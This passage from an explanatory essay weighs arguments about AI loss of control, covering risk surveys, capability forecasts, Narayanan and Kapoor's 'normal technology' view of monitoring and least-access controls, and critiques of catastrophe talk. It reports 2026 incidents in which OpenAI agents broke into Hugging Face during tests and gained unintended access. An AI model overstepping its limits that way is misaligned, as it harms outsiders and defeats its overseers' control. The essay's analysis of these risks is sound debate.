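| The outcome in the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

The second row describes one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but the difference between 5 and 10 per cent means little because a change of wording can produce it.

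Forecasts from late 2026 are more alarming about capability. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. The chance that such an AI will try to do so and succeed is lower.

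Later the same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Kokotajlo's estimate as over 50 per cent and Erdil's as about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects robots in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is a much easier task than repairing a chip plant.

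Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a warning in September that is more closely related to replication. He said that, without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). His warning concerns the technical environment, and the agents would not need to be self-sufficient for it to come true.

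These surveys and forecasts bear only indirectly on the environmental argument, because none of their questions is about whether people will keep control of their physical environment, whether AI will replicate against its owners' wishes, or whether anyone will use AI to alter the climate. People could lose control of their surroundings without going extinct, so extinction is too narrow a measure. Disempowerment is too broad, because it includes losing political power on an undamaged planet.

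### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both the use of such probabilities and the picture of AI behind them. They call AI "normal" in the sense that people can manage it with institutions and methods like those used for other powerful technologies. They do not consider it trivial, and compare it to electricity and the Industrial Revolution.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the debate should be about power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans can change the climate because they have knowledge and tools that their distant ancestors lacked, though their brains are much the same. By the same reasoning, an AI system becomes powerful only if it has access to tools, money and machinery. The title of Narayanan's 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, is a fair summary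 of this claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. Capable AI first gains power, and powerful AI then acts against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first step, which they think can be prevented in many ways. Companies can give each system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible and monitor it for unusual behaviour. Auditors can test systems before use. Banks and safety regulators have their own checks on important decisions, so no single failure would give AI control.

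They also expect careless companies to suffer. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove which product caused which harm. Environmental damage from a machine economy might be equally hard to trace. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces have some of the strongest reasons to let machines act without approval.

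#### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research may reveal the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. They doubt that an AI told to make paperclips would seize the world's resources to do it, because a system that took orders so literally would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. They regard deception as a problem that engineers can work on, using AI to help detect it.

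They object to estimates like Carlsmith's because there are no similar past events to count, as an insurer counts car accidents, and no precise model of AI takeover from which to calculate the odds, as a poker player can. This is a strong reason not to treat 5 per cent as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small. People who decide without numbers still have to judge how much the danger matters. Estimates remain useful for finding where two people disagree, as they did for Carlsmith and Soares.

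#### Resilience or prevention

Because nobody can resolve this uncertainty soon, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or organisations control powerful AI. If most companies relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, as when worms in the 2000s spread among computers running Windows.

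The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), which asked whether AI is normal and concluded that its dangers are not normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time. They would use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They conceded that attackers do not have to wait for organisations' slow adoption of AI, and that governments have so far invested too little in resilience.

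This advice works well for replicating software, because people can repair or replace infected machines no matter who released the worm. It works much less well for damage that people cannot undo. For example, preparation would not let people quickly remove a warming gas that lasts for centuries, so preventing its release matters more than recovering from it.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* gives a more general reply. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Electricity also spread slowly, but it could not plan how to spread faster, as AI might. Narayanan partly allows for this. In a July talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he said the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

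In November he and two colleagues announced a research organisation that will look for signs of such a break. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a widening gap between open-ended work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI is advancing quickly. They had leading agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is sensible because such results can go out of date within months.

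### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

Other critics think that merely discussing the argument does harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many compared AI with a human rival or assumed that it would become conscious, and one predicted that machines would become aware of their own mortality. Few discussed who owns the infrastructure or how much power large technology companies already have. The reviewers think such work draws attention away from present harms, including biased policing and dependence on a few private firms.

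Bareis and colleagues' criticism of those papers is convincing, but a review of weak papers cannot refute the stronger ones. The argument about the environment also needs none of the assumptions about consciousness. Bareis and colleagues searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, before the replication tests and break-ins of 2026. They deliberately left out the blogs, books and reports where much of the debate takes place.

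Critics also say that AI companies benefit from talk of losing control of AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong remedies. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warned investigators that words such as "rogue" could help OpenAI's defence by turning attention from the managers' decisions to the model's behaviour.

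The security professor Alan Woodward also rejects the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He is probably right that the agents did not rebel, but an agent that breaks into another company to finish its task is dangerous either way. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes the opposite complaint, that few people were ready to face what the attack implied. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

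People can blame OpenAI for the break-in and still fear the technology, since the company built agents that behave this way and failed to contain them. A company's claim can be true even when the company benefits from it, but that benefit is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain. The worm experiment led from the University of Toronto is one such piece of evidence. Amodei's call for a slower pace would delay his own company's products, though it might also hold back rivals.

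The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from other concerns, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but remained at least as concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle whether legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem for the other.

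### What changed in 2026

The break-ins did not fully fit either side's view. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in less important settings, and it did appear in tests, but the tests themselves harmed outsiders. The agents also gained access that nobody had meant to give them, which weakens the assurance that people decide how much power AI receives.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their longest work on safety since the original essay. It offers a middle ground between AI safety researchers, who mostly treat the incidents as a failure of alignment, and cybersecurity specialists. By November they were calling alignment one part of a broad set of defences, with resilience at the centre, though their emphasis has changed more than their conclusion.

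The incidents also bear on an old disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares about warnings. Soares predicted that society would fail to act on any warning short of catastrophe, as he thought it had failed to learn from COVID. Carlsmith expected a vivid disaster to provoke research bans and international action, and pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. The 2026 break-ins did far less damage than either man had in mind, yet they led to inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. That is a stronger response than Soares seemed to expect, although starting an inquiry is much easier than halting research.

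Patel found that Kokotajlo and Erdil, whom he had expected to argue, agreed on a great deal. Both thought that even a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years called for a serious plan. They disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people if the systems vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and about whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of present models is evidence of how such systems would behave.

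Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts, while others concern who has to prove what:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do open-ended research well enough to speed up its own development? | Fact | Repeated tests on long, untidy projects |
| Can institutions stop capable AI from gaining power? | Fact | Tests against active defenders, and records of real incidents |
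| Would far more capable AI still treat people well? | Fact | Research on models' goals, though only in part |
| Must companies show that AI is safe, or must governments show that it is dangerous? | Burden of proof | A political decision |

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that sceptics could once assume AI was unable to do a task until someone showed otherwise, but that after so many successes they should now explain why AI could not match a given human ability. This is reasonable, but it applies only to capability. It does not follow that sceptics must also prove that AI will never seek power or ruin the climate.

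Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone who wants the state to restrict AI before harm has occurred must justify the restriction, especially if it falls on people who did not cause the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. Those who fear an irreversible loss answer that conclusive evidence might come too late. The two positions are easier to reconcile for particular measures than in general. Cutting a test network off from the internet causes little disruption and can be undone at once, so modest evidence should be enough to require it. A permanent ban on a field of research would need a much stronger case.
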